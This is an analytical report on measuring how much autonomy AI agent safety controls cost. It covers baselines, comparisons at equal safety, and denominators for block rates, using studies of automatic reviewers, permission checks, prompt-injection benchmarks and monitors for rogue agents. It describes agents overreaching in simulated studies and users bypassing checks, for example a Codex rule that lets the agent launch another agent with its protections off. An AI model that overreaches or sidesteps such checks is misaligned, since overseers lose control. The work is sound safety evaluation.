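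Yan recommends that a control that blocks an authorised action should give a stable reason and let the user approve exactly that action. A stable reason would help the user foresee the next block, and the option to approve would let the agent escalate once instead of having to stop.

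## The choice of baseline and of an equal level of safety

The cost of a control is a difference, so the baseline can change its sign as well as its size. Suppose a permission checker stops an agent once per session, while manual approval would stop it 40 times. Four baselines then give four different answers:

| Baseline | Stops per session without the checker | Effect of the checker |
|---|---|---|
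| No control | 0 | 1 more stop |
| Manual approval of every action | 40 | 39 fewer stops |
| What users really do | 21 | 20 fewer stops |
| No deployment | No session | A whole session's work gained |

The third row assumes that a quarter of sessions run with all checks off. In half of the others, the user has written rules that waive 60% of the prompts. The average is then 0.25 × 0 + 0.375 × 16 + 0.375 × 40 = 21 stops.

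The automatic reviewer in Codex, for example, removes most approval prompts, but Trębacz and colleagues write that it "sacrifices speed for security" compared with unrestricted access.

### Four candidate baselines

An agent with no controls is the best baseline for isolating what a control does. It requires no assumptions about how people behave, and researchers can use it for any control. An engineer looking for unnecessary blocks should therefore start with this baseline. But many organisations would never run an agent without controls, so their agents would never have had the freedom they appear to lose in this comparison.

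Tests without attacks also make an uncontrolled agent look more capable than it would be under attack. Every test in WASP, the benchmark of simulated websites, contains an attack. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues designed, completed at least as many of these tasks as the unprotected agent with all four models on both websites. With o4-mini on the copy of Reddit, Prudentia completed 63.9% and the unprotected agent 36.1%, because injected instructions often confused the unprotected agent.

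Manual approval is the natural baseline for a product that would otherwise ask about every action. It suits automatic reviewers especially well, because they replace a person at the same point in the agent's loop. But it is very easy to beat. A reviewer that approved everything would remove every prompt and score better on this measure than any reviewer that protects the user.

Users' actual behavior is the right baseline for predicting how a new control will change their work, but it varies between groups and over time. If users loosen their settings every month, the same control will seem to take away more freedom every month.

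For some work, the realistic alternative to a controlled agent is no agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56.1% said they would never grant it administrator rights. Yet 82.2% were more likely to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and 55.1% were more likely to do so when safeguards limited risky actions. For these respondents, a sandbox may be the reason they use an agent at all. The drawback of using no agent as the baseline is that nearly every control then looks like a gain, since even an agent that can finish only one task in ten does more than one that nobody uses. Survey answers are also weak evidence of what an organisation would have refused to deploy.

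### The mismatch in earlier studies

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies of information-flow defences, including those of FIDES and CaMeL, used an unfair baseline. The studies compared the tasks a defended agent finished without human help (TCR@0) to the tasks an undefended agent finished when every action went ahead, which amounts to unlimited human approvals (TCR@∞). On that comparison, strict defences seemed to lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

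The runs by Kolluri and colleagues show how much this matters. The table gives the change in completion, in percentage points, when FIDES replaces the undefended agent:

| Model | FIDES with no approvals, undefended agent with unlimited approvals | Both with no approvals | Both with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −21.9 | +22.3 | −15.9 |
| o3-mini | −12.4 | +25.8 | +1.8 |
| o4-mini | −16.9 | +20.4 | +5.6 |
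| GPT-5 | −15.2 | +22.0 | +6.6 |

In the mismatched comparison, FIDES appears to reduce the number of tasks completed with all four models. When neither agent may ask for help, FIDES has a large advantage, because many of the other agent's actions need a person's approval. When both have unlimited approvals, the loss disappears for the three reasoning models but not for GPT-4o. The mismatch therefore can't explain most of GPT-4o's loss, and that model does finish fewer tasks when it has to work with hidden text.

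The arithmetic in the first comparison is correct, since an agent with no controls does finish its tasks without asking anyone. The first column correctly gives the autonomy a company gave up for protection from attacks if it would otherwise have let the agent run freely, while the second is correct if the company would have required approval for every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues choose the second because they assume that real agents default to human approval for such actions.

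The choice can be turned into a question about numbers. With o3-mini, the undefended agent finishes 62.5% of tasks without help if it runs freely and 24.3% if it needs approvals that nobody gives. FIDES finishes 50.1%. If a share w of deployments would otherwise have run freely, FIDES raises the average only when:

50.1 > 62.5w + 24.3 × (1 − w)

This holds when w is below about 68%. The same calculation gives thresholds of 50% for GPT-4o, 55% for o4-mini and 59% for GPT-5. FIDES therefore increases unaided work unless more than half to two thirds of agents, depending on the model, would have run without approvals.

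### Whether people approve every action

The premise was partly true of products in early 2026. GitHub's Copilot Chat, Kolluri and colleagues' example, could read on its own but asked for permission before other tool calls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Claude Code's default mode at the time as asking about every action. But Codex, Copilot's agent mode and sandboxed Claude Code asked only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary.

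The premise has since become less accurate. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), from version 2.1.283 onward, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, unless auto mode is unavailable, in which case they still start with manual approval.

Many users had stopped approving every action before the default changed. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Permission checks were off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions.

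A rule can be narrow and harmless, such as one that allows a test command. But Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that run whatever code the agent writes. The second kind gives almost as much freedom as the first, because a Python script can delete files or send data. (Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. On the first reading, 48% of active users had a very broad rule. On the second, about 24% did.)

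Trębacz and colleagues found the same workaround inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command that began with "python". One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another Codex agent with that agent's protections turned off.

Whether automatic review gives an agent more autonomy depends on whether its user relied on these workarounds. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so actions that those rules used to let through are now checked. Gusto, the payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a denial. The agent gained autonomy if its engineer had been answering prompts, but lost a little if the engineer would have bypassed them.

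Other evidence supports the premise for some people. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Although 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people who don't work in software each wrote four rules for an assistant, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10.

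AgentDojo's tasks, such as handling email and making payments, are more like the ones in this study than like programming, so the premise is reasonable for new users of an office assistant. But the participants wrote their rules once, for a simulation that took about 11 minutes. Some might have switched to "allow" after several weeks of prompts, as many programmers did.

For experienced programmers, the premise is too strong. If 25% of sessions ran freely and all others had full manual approval, the share running freely would be well below FIDES's break-even point with every model. If 48% of the remaining sessions also ran freely because of broad rules, the total would be 61%, which is near or beyond break-even. This comparison is rough because it applies the habits of Claude Code users to a different kind of agent.

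### Why higher output does not show cause

If automatic review replaces approval prompts, users might get more done. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. But the announcement doesn't identify the comparison group, and the customers chose whether to adopt auto mode.

If the comparison is with colleagues who did not adopt it, differences between the two groups could produce the whole effect. Suppose heavy users ship 10 pull requests a week and light users ship 6, whichever mode they use. If 75% of adopters and 30% of other users are heavy users, the averages are:

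- Adopters: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9.0
- Others: 0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 6 = 7.2

People who adopt auto mode could ship 25% more than people who don't, even if auto mode had no effect. The heaviest users of an agent are likely to adopt it more often, because they see the most permission prompts and have the strongest reason to remove them. If Anthropic instead compared the same people before and after adoption, new models or growing experience could explain a rise in output.

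A company could measure the effect by giving auto mode to randomly chosen teams. The change of default in August also created a natural experiment. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans switched to auto mode unless users had set another default, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Researchers could compare how output changed in the two groups over the same weeks. The groups differ in other ways, but the comparison would remove much of the bias caused by the keenest users adopting auto mode first. Anthropic announced its 25% figure a week before the switch, so the figure can't come from such a comparison.

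Even a proven 25% gain would apply only to the baseline in the study. Teams that had used manual approval would probably gain more than teams that had turned it off.

### Comparing costs at equal safety

A control can also appear to reduce an agent's autonomy only slightly because it provides little protection. For example, a checker that allows everything has a false-block rate of zero. A fair comparison of two checkers uses their false-block rates at the same miss rate.

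Suppose two checkers each give every action a danger score and block the actions above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but blocks more legitimate ones:

| Dangerous actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked by A | Legitimate actions blocked by B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 12% | 4% |

Each column describes a trade-off curve. Both curves get steeper at the strict end, because the last dangerous actions to be caught look much like ordinary ones. At the 5% setting, A blocks 12% and B blocks 4%. But if one company sells A at the 20% setting, where it blocks only 1%, and another sells B at the 5% setting, B will seem to reduce autonomy four times as much as A. The curves also cross, so A is better for someone who can accept a miss rate of 40%, and B is better for someone who needs 10%.

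Anthropic's early test of auto mode measured two points on the trade-off between false blocks and misses. The fast stage alone blocked 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, while both stages together blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. If 10 in every 100,000 actions are dangerous, adding the second stage avoids about 8,100 false blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile if each extra miss does less harm than about 7,800 false blocks. If 1,000 in every 100,000 are dangerous, the threshold falls to about 77 false blocks per extra miss.

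Such weighing is unnecessary when one control is both safer and less intrusive. Auto mode met that standard in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, where it stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. But the result may not hold for other kinds of action. On the ambiguous tasks in the study by Yang and colleagues, the checkers in all three products missed most unauthorised actions, and nobody measured how many a person would have caught.

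Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Because these are shares of flagged sessions only, auto mode's apparent advantage could disappear across all sessions. For example, if the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the overall rates would be at least 0.063% and 0.072%.

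How much safety a control adds also depends on the model it supervises. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each:

| Agent | Successful attacks, no permission checks | Successful attacks, automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |

Automatic review prevented about 13 successful attacks per 100 attempts for Codex and almost none for Claude Code, whose models already resisted nearly all of them. On this threat alone, even a small loss of autonomy would be hard to justify for Claude Code. The reviewer may still be worthwhile because it also stops the agent's own mistakes. (OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test.)

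### When a person makes the final decision

The safety of a control that asks for approval depends on the person giving it as well as the software. Yan compared three designs with 113 people who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading bank records to help plan a trip budget.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
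|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automatic review, with prompts for doubtful actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

If autonomy is measured only by prompts, the assistant has far more of it under the users' own rules than when users must approve every action. But the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), so the two designs don't provide equal safety. The difference in time could be due to chance. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules.

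The automatic reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the user, but the design blocked only 53.9% of them because users approved the rest. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a reviewer would stop every action caused by an attack, so they treat their designs as equally secure. If real reviewers miss many attacks, manual approval is less safe than they assume, and the comparison understates the benefit of an information-flow defence.

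What counts as unsafe is also disputable. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under users' own rules, participants had approved 133 when asked, which arguably authorised them. On that view, only the 15 that went ahead without individual approval were unsafe, or 6% of the 245 overreach actions in that group, and the safety gap is much smaller.

Control evaluations test whether safety measures would work against a model trying to get around them. They are designed to compare measures at equal strictness, by fixing a tolerated rate of false alarms or a budget for human review and then reporting safety and usefulness together.

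### The same reliability with different amounts of review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary errors. It fixes the reliability that an agent and its human reviewers must reach together, then measures how much of the work needs human review.

Their test uses 750 audits of medical records. In one, the agent must decide whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and a percentage for its confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a human. Reliability is then:

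share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

No people took part in the review, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. For each of 16 agents, they used half of the cases to find the threshold that required the least review while keeping reliability at least five percentage points above the target. They then tested that threshold on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the target itself.

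Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them as equals. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, which means GPT-5.4 required about a third more human work.

The difference comes from how well each agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5's confidence is higher for the right one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4's about 60%. Once the doubtful cases had gone to review, about 84% of Sonnet 5's remaining answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. Sonnet 5's estimated reliability was therefore 0.704 × 83.7% + 0.296 × 90% = 85.6%, and GPT-5.4's was 82.8%. Sonnet 5 needed less review and was still more reliable, so its advantage doesn't depend on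 a lower standard.

Whether Sonnet 5 gains or loses autonomy also depends on the baseline. It loses the final decision on 29.6% of cases compared with working alone, but gains it on 70.4% compared with a hospital where people do every audit. If the hospital requires 76% reliability, the second comparison is more realistic, because neither agent reaches that level alone.

The gap between the agents grows with the target:

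| Reliability target | Review needed, Sonnet 5 | Review needed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 12.0% | 12.5%, but did not qualify |
| 76% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 80% | 41.6% | 59.2% |

(Both agents exceed 71% without help. They still need some review at that target because of the five-point margin.)

Ranking models at a single reliability target can be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. But at the 76% target, people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's confidence scores took only a limited set of values, so the nearest usable threshold gave 87.4% reliability, far above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores took so few values that it could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing whole curves.

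The results also depend on what counts as success. About 22% of all runs had a serious flaw in how the agent reached its verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted these as failures even if the verdict was right, the review needed at 76% rose to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4, and the gap roughly halved.

The assumption about human accuracy matters even more. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, they need to review 68.8% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 41.6% with Sonnet 5, a gap of 27 percentage points. If reviewers are always right, the figures are 27.2% and 25.6%, a gap of only 1.6 points. Their accuracy could well be below 90%, because they would receive the cases where the agent's confidence was low, and people may find those harder too. A hospital would have to test its own reviewers on such cases to learn whether the choice between these two agents makes much difference.

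## The choice of denominator

A log may record how many times a control blocked or stopped an agent, but to get a rate, researchers must divide that number by something, such as actions, sessions or hours. Even when they agree on the baseline and the level of safety, they can calculate a rate of 1% or 0.03% from the same log, depending on what they divide by.

### OpenAI's snapshot, divided six ways

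In the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked 720 of 10,000 Codex actions and denied 7. After 3 of the denials, the agent stopped to ask the user.

| Count | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 denials | 720 reviewed actions | 0.97% |
| 7 denials | 10,000 actions | 0.07% |
| 3 stops | 7 denials | 43% |
| 3 stops | 720 reviewed actions | 0.42% |
| 3 stops | 10,000 actions | 0.03% |
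| 720 stops under manual approval | 3 stops under automatic review | 240 times fewer stops |

OpenAI's published approval rates, 99.1% of reviewed actions and 99.93% of all actions, correspond to the first two rows.

The rate per reviewed action mostly reflects how strict the reviewer is with the requests it receives, but it also depends on where the sandbox boundary lies. Suppose OpenAI widened the sandbox so that 620 harmless requests no longer needed review, and the reviewer still denied the same 7 of the remaining 100. The rate would rise from 1% to 7%, although the agent would face the same denials.

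The rate per action depends on how the agent divides up its work. If a new version of Codex took 10,000 more actions inside the sandbox because it read files in smaller pieces, the share of actions denied would halve, but the user would still face 3 stops. The false-block rate has the same weakness, because harmless file reads count as legitimate actions.

The 240-fold ratio does not measure how often the developer was interrupted to begin with. A developer whose agent takes 500 actions a day would answer 36 prompts a day under manual approval and about one a week under automatic review. If the agent takes only 20 actions a day, manual approval would produce only one or two prompts a day, so automatic review would spare the developer very little interruption.

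### From actions to sessions

Users are more likely to care about how many of their sessions a control disrupts. If each action has an independent chance p of a false block, the chance that a session of n actions contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.4% per action, the rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on its employees' tool calls, this gives:

| Actions in the session | Chance of at least one false block |
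|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 500 | 87% |

The same checker can therefore wrongly block one action in 250 and disrupt one in three sessions of 100 actions. To disrupt only one in ten of those sessions, it could wrongly block no more than about one action in 1,000.

In practice, false blocks are not independent. One developer may spend all day on live servers, where a checker is stricter, while another only edits documentation. Agents also retry blocked actions. Suppose that 90% of sessions carry no risk of a false block and the other 10% have a rate of 4% per action. The average rate is still 0.4%, but only 9.8% of 100-action sessions contain a false block, compared with 33% if blocks were independent. The affected sessions average about four false blocks each.

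At this rate, a hundred sessions of 100 actions would contain 40 false blocks. At most 40 sessions could have one, and at least 2 must, because auto mode hands control back to the user after 20 blocks in a session. The share of disrupted sessions could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 40%, depending on how the blocks cluster.

Hospital data show how strong clustering can be. Smart infusion pumps warn staff when a programmed dose looks wrong. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports alerts on 4.3% of infusion starts but only 2.5% of unique infusions. Every infusion has at least one start, so if alerts were independent, the second figure could not be lower than the first. Alerts must have recurred on the same infusions. There were 15,720 alerts for 264,470 infusions, or about 2.4 for each infusion that had any.

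Clustering also means that a sample holds less information than the same number of independent actions would. Ji and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole prompts instead of single actions when they calculated confidence intervals. This made little difference to the miss rate because their sessions averaged only two state-changing actions each, but the effect can be large in longer sessions. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where n is the number of actions per session and r is the correlation between decisions in the same session. With 50 actions per session and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 10.8, so 10,000 actions provide about as much information as 930 independent ones. Anthropic reports how many actions it sampled but not how many sessions they came from.

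A developer can avoid the conversion by controlling false alarms per run from the start. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, describe a guard that gives each step a risk score and interrupts the agent when the score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, they take n harmless runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these maxima from lowest to highest. If α is the share of harmless runs they are willing to interrupt, they use the maximum at position:

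k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

With 99 runs and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the 90th-ranked score. The method works however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other, but future runs must resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On held-out runs from the same benchmark, DreamGuard raised false alarms on 3.7% of harmless runs (apparently one of 27). With the same thresholds, the rate was 29.4% on harmless runs in AgentDojo.

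### Cursor's 7% and Gusto's 10%

Two of the published figures are rates per chat or session. Gomes and McPeak report that 7% of Cursor chats had an interruption, and Vorwerck reports that 10% of Gusto sessions had an auto mode denial.

The Gusto and Cursor figures count different events, so Cursor's checker isn't necessarily the less intrusive one. A Gusto session counts if the checker denied anything, even if the agent immediately found another route. A Cursor chat counts only if the user was interrupted. In OpenAI's snapshot, 3 of 7 denials led to a stop. If the same share of Cursor's blocks interrupted the user, and no chat had more than one block, about 16% of chats would contain a block.

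The denominators are uncertain as well. Cursor's 7% is a share of all chats in its Auto-review mode, presumably including chats where the agent did nothing that needed review. If half the chats needed no review, 14% of the rest had an interruption. Gusto's figure may include sessions in other permission modes, which can't contain an auto mode denial. If 70% of the sessions ran in auto mode, the denial rate among those was also 14%.

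OpenAI's snapshot is not enough to determine the ranking because it doesn't give the number of sessions. If the 10,000 actions came from 200 sessions of 50 actions each, at most 3.5% of sessions had a denial, but if they came from 20 sessions of 500, as many as 35% could have had one.

Gomes and McPeak also mention that some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Cursor's checker blocks 4% of the actions it reviews, and only a small share of actions needs review. If that share is 10%, the checker blocks 0.4% of all actions. If the customers' 40% was a share of all actions, the improvement was then a hundredfold, rather than the tenfold suggested by comparing 40% with 4%.

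Rates per session also rise when sessions get longer. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, and auto mode led engineers to let the agent take 200 actions per session instead of 50, the share of sessions with at least one false block would rise from 18% to 55%. The agent would still do the same amount of work between false blocks, on average.

### How many blocks are mistaken

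Someone who sees a block will want to know whether to believe it. The false-block rate can't answer this, because its denominator is legitimate actions, not blocks. Let f be the false-block rate, m the miss rate and d the share of actions that are dangerous. The share of blocks that are mistaken is:

f × (1 − d) ÷ [f × (1 − d) + (1 − m) × d]

With the 0.4% and 17% from Anthropic's early test of auto mode, 100,000 actions would produce these results:

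| Dangerous actions | False blocks | Correct blocks | Mistaken share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 8 | 98% |
| 100 | 400 | 83 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 396 | 830 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 360 | 8,300 | 4% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row. If a company released a better agent that attempted a tenth as many dangerous actions, the mistaken share could rise from 32% to 83% with hardly any change in the number of false blocks. Users might conclude that the checker had got worse and start to override it.

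*StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for rogue agents, does this calculation for a test set in which 8.1% of cases were rogue. The monitor LLMJudge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the others, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. StaticGuard, which looks for fixed patterns, caught 86% of the rogue cases but raised false alarms on 78% of the others, so only 8.9% of its alerts were correct, hardly better than picking cases at random. The 8.1% rate seems far too high for ordinary work, though *StepShield* calls it realistic. If one case in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of LLMJudge's alerts would be correct.

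The share of alarms that are mistaken is easy to confuse with the share of safe runs that set off an alarm. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao et al., 2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were on safe runs, across four combinations of monitor and dataset. The paper calls this a high false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of safe runs that set off an alarm, which could be much lower. The share of alarms that are mistaken would probably be higher in everyday use, where unsafe runs are rarer than in safety benchmarks. Raising the alarm threshold would not reliably reduce it, because the monitors gave safe and unsafe runs similar scores.

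Product logs alone aren't enough to calculate either rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a screening system for agents in production, warns that block rates don't estimate error rates unless somebody labels the cases independently. Cursor's 4% and Gusto's 10% are block rates. Vorwerck presents the 10% as evidence that auto mode has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks, but a checker that blocked actions at random could produce the same figure. The article's better evidence is an engineer's remark that the blocks they had encountered made sense.

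Measuring the false-block rate takes fairly little work. With 100 dangerous actions in 100,000, reviewers would have to label only 483 blocks to find the 400 false ones. Dividing 400 by all 100,000 actions would then give almost exactly the right rate, because nearly all actions are legitimate. Measuring the miss rate takes far more work. The 17 missed actions would be spread among 99,517 allowed ones, so reviewers would have to label about 5,900 allowed actions to find each miss. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer on synthetic dangers because internal traffic contains too few real ones.

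### When the ranking reverses

The choice of denominator can also change which of two controls looks better. For example, two controls might be applied to the same 1,000 legitimate actions, spread evenly over 20 tasks. Control A reviews every action, and its false blocks all fall in two tasks. Control B reviews only 100 actions, and each of its false blocks falls in a different task.

| | Control A | Control B |
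|---|---|---|
| False blocks | 10 | 5 |
| Per reviewed action | 1% | 5% |
| Per legitimate action | 1% | 0.5% |
| Tasks with a false block | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| False blocks per task | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A looks better per reviewed action, while B looks better per legitimate action. Even "per task" is ambiguous, because B has fewer false blocks per task but affects a larger share of tasks.

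Which control costs more autonomy depends on what happens after a block. If each block costs one quick retry, B costs half as much as A. If the first block ends the task, A loses 2 tasks and B loses 5. If a user takes 20 minutes to respond to every block, A costs 200 minutes and B costs 100. But if the user can respond to the first block by waiving the rule for the rest of the task, A costs only 40 minutes and B still costs 100. (A also makes ten times as many checks. At 0.6 seconds each, StepGuard's speed, that would be 10 minutes against 1.)

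Measurements per action and per task also disagree in the study by Ji and colleagues. On tasks about restarting services, auto mode wrongly blocked 13 of 40 legitimate actions, the highest rate of the four kinds of task. Yet these were the only tasks on which the agent did better with the checker, safely completing 59.4% of them compared with 43.8% without it. Ji and colleagues attribute the gain to the checker blocking unauthorised restarts, but it blocked only one unauthorised action on these tasks, while the agent safely completed five more of the 32. Most of the gain must have another cause, such as chance or a change in what the agent tried after a block.

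### Denominators that leave cases out

A rate can also mislead because of how researchers chose the cases in its denominator. Anthropic reported rates of serious unrequested harm of 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, but these cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

To cancel auto mode's advantage, the safety systems would have to flag its sessions at least 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4). That could happen if, for example, a denial made a flag more likely, because the denominator for auto mode would then include more sessions in which the checker had already prevented the harm. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Measuring per session rather than per hour, however, may bias the comparison against auto mode, because its sessions probably contain more work.

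OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate also has a selected denominator, since Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests that users had approved. This is a practical way to find legitimate actions, but it depends on the users' judgement. If a user approved a dangerous request by reflex and the reviewer denied it, the correct denial would count against the reviewer.

Removing duplicates also changes the denominator. To test their checker, Gomes and McPeak reduced about 12 hours of developer sessions to 6,122 labelled rows, partly by deduplicating common actions. Suppose developers run one test command 500 times and ten rarer commands once each, and the checker wrongly blocks one of the rare ones. The false-block rate is 0.2% of attempts (1 in 510) but 9% of distinct commands (1 in 11). The rate per distinct command is more useful for finding weak spots in the checker, and the rate per attempt is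 more useful for predicting how often it will interrupt people.

Users also change the denominator when they write rules that waive routine prompts. A larger share of the remaining prompts should then warrant refusal, yet the approval rate in Claude Code rose from 93% to 97%. This slightly strengthens the case that many people approve by reflex.

### Alerts per order, visit and working day

Hospitals faced the same choice with electronic health records, which interrupt clinicians with alerts about things like drug doses. *Alert burden in pediatric hospitals* (2021) measured these alerts at six health systems in four ways: per patient encounter, per inpatient day, per 100 orders, and per clinician-day (a day on which a clinician used the system). One aim was to find out how the choice of measure affects which users seem most burdened.

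The choice of denominator can change which clinician appears more burdened. In an invented example, a trainee places 100 orders in a day and gets 10 alerts, while a specialist places 8 orders and gets 4. The specialist gets five times as many alerts per order, but the trainee gets two and a half times as many per day. A hospital looking for badly designed alerts should start with the specialist's orders, while one worried about exhausted staff should start with the trainee. For AI agents, an order is like an action, an encounter like a task, and a clinician-day like a user's working day. Published figures for agents rarely use the working day as the denominator.

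A high rate may also reflect difficult work. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* uses alerts per encounter as a marker of the complexity of a clinician's work, because patients with several conditions and many drugs trigger more alerts. A team that runs agents on live servers will probably see more blocks per task than a team that uses them to edit documentation, even with the same checker. The study also uses the proportion of alerts that are repeated as a stand-in for the proportion that are uninformative. A company could easily calculate the equivalent for an agent, the share of blocks that repeat an earlier block in the same session.

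A burden measured in time can look small when people skim or ignore what they are shown. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where inpatient alerts interrupted staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of their time. That is less than half of one full-time job and under 5 seconds per alert. The same paper cites research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. Reading every alert carefully would have taken staff much longer. Human-seconds per agent action can fall for the same reason, so a low figure is good only if reviewers still catch bad requests.

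### Miles per disengagement

Driverless cars provide the longest public record of this kind. California required companies to report every disengagement, meaning each time a test driver took over or the system gave up control. Waymo (2019) reported 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2018, or one every 11,017 miles. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) gives 2019 rates of about one every 1,700 miles for Zoox and one every 118 for Apple.

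Some miles are much easier than others. Urmson (2018), in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress*, points out that miles on uncongested freeways are easy to accumulate but less instructive than miles in a difficult city. Urmson runs Aurora, a company that develops driverless vehicles. With invented figures, the mix of roads can reverse a ranking completely:

| | Miles per disengagement, freeway | Miles per disengagement, city | Share of miles on freeways | Miles per disengagement, overall |
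|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 6,900 |
| Company B | 25,000 | 1,250 | 10% | 1,400 |

B's cars go 25% further between disengagements on both kinds of road, but its overall figure is five times worse because it drives a smaller share of its miles on freeways. File reads affect an agent's false-block rate in the same way that freeway miles affect a car's disengagement rate. A company whose agents mostly read files will report a very low false-block rate per action, even if its checker is poor at judging deletions.

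The mix can also change over time. Apple's 118 miles per disengagement was up from about one mile a year earlier, and the company had cut its test mileage sharply. Better software, different routes or a different testing programme may each explain some of the change.

California's reports also had a problem in the numerator, because they included precautionary takeovers. A company could improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. There was plenty of data, as test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV (2026). But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state has dropped disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a takeover only if it follows a failure that prevents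 the system from driving reliably. The new rules also collect data on hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. A company that runs AI agents could similarly report stops caused by false blocks separately from stops where asking was sensible.

The same amount of help can look very different depending on the denominator, as figures from the robotaxi company Cruise show. In 2023, Gizmodo reported, its chief executive said that staff assisted the cars remotely 2% to 4% of the time. The company also said that a session of assistance typically occurred every four to five miles. At an average speed of 12 miles an hour, both are true if a session lasts between about 24 seconds and a minute. Cruise needed the share of time to plan staffing. At 3%, one assistant could in principle serve about 33 cars, though fewer in practice because requests bunch together. A passenger would notice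 the frequency more, since a nine-mile ride would include about two sessions.

### Which denominator for which question

Users, the organisations that operate agents and the teams responsible for safety need different rates:

| Who is asking | Question | Count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | How often will I have to stop my own work? | Stops for the user | Working days, or sessions of a stated length |
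| User | Should I believe this block? | Mistaken blocks | All blocks |
| Operator | How many people must be available to help? | Minutes of human attention | Hours of agent work |
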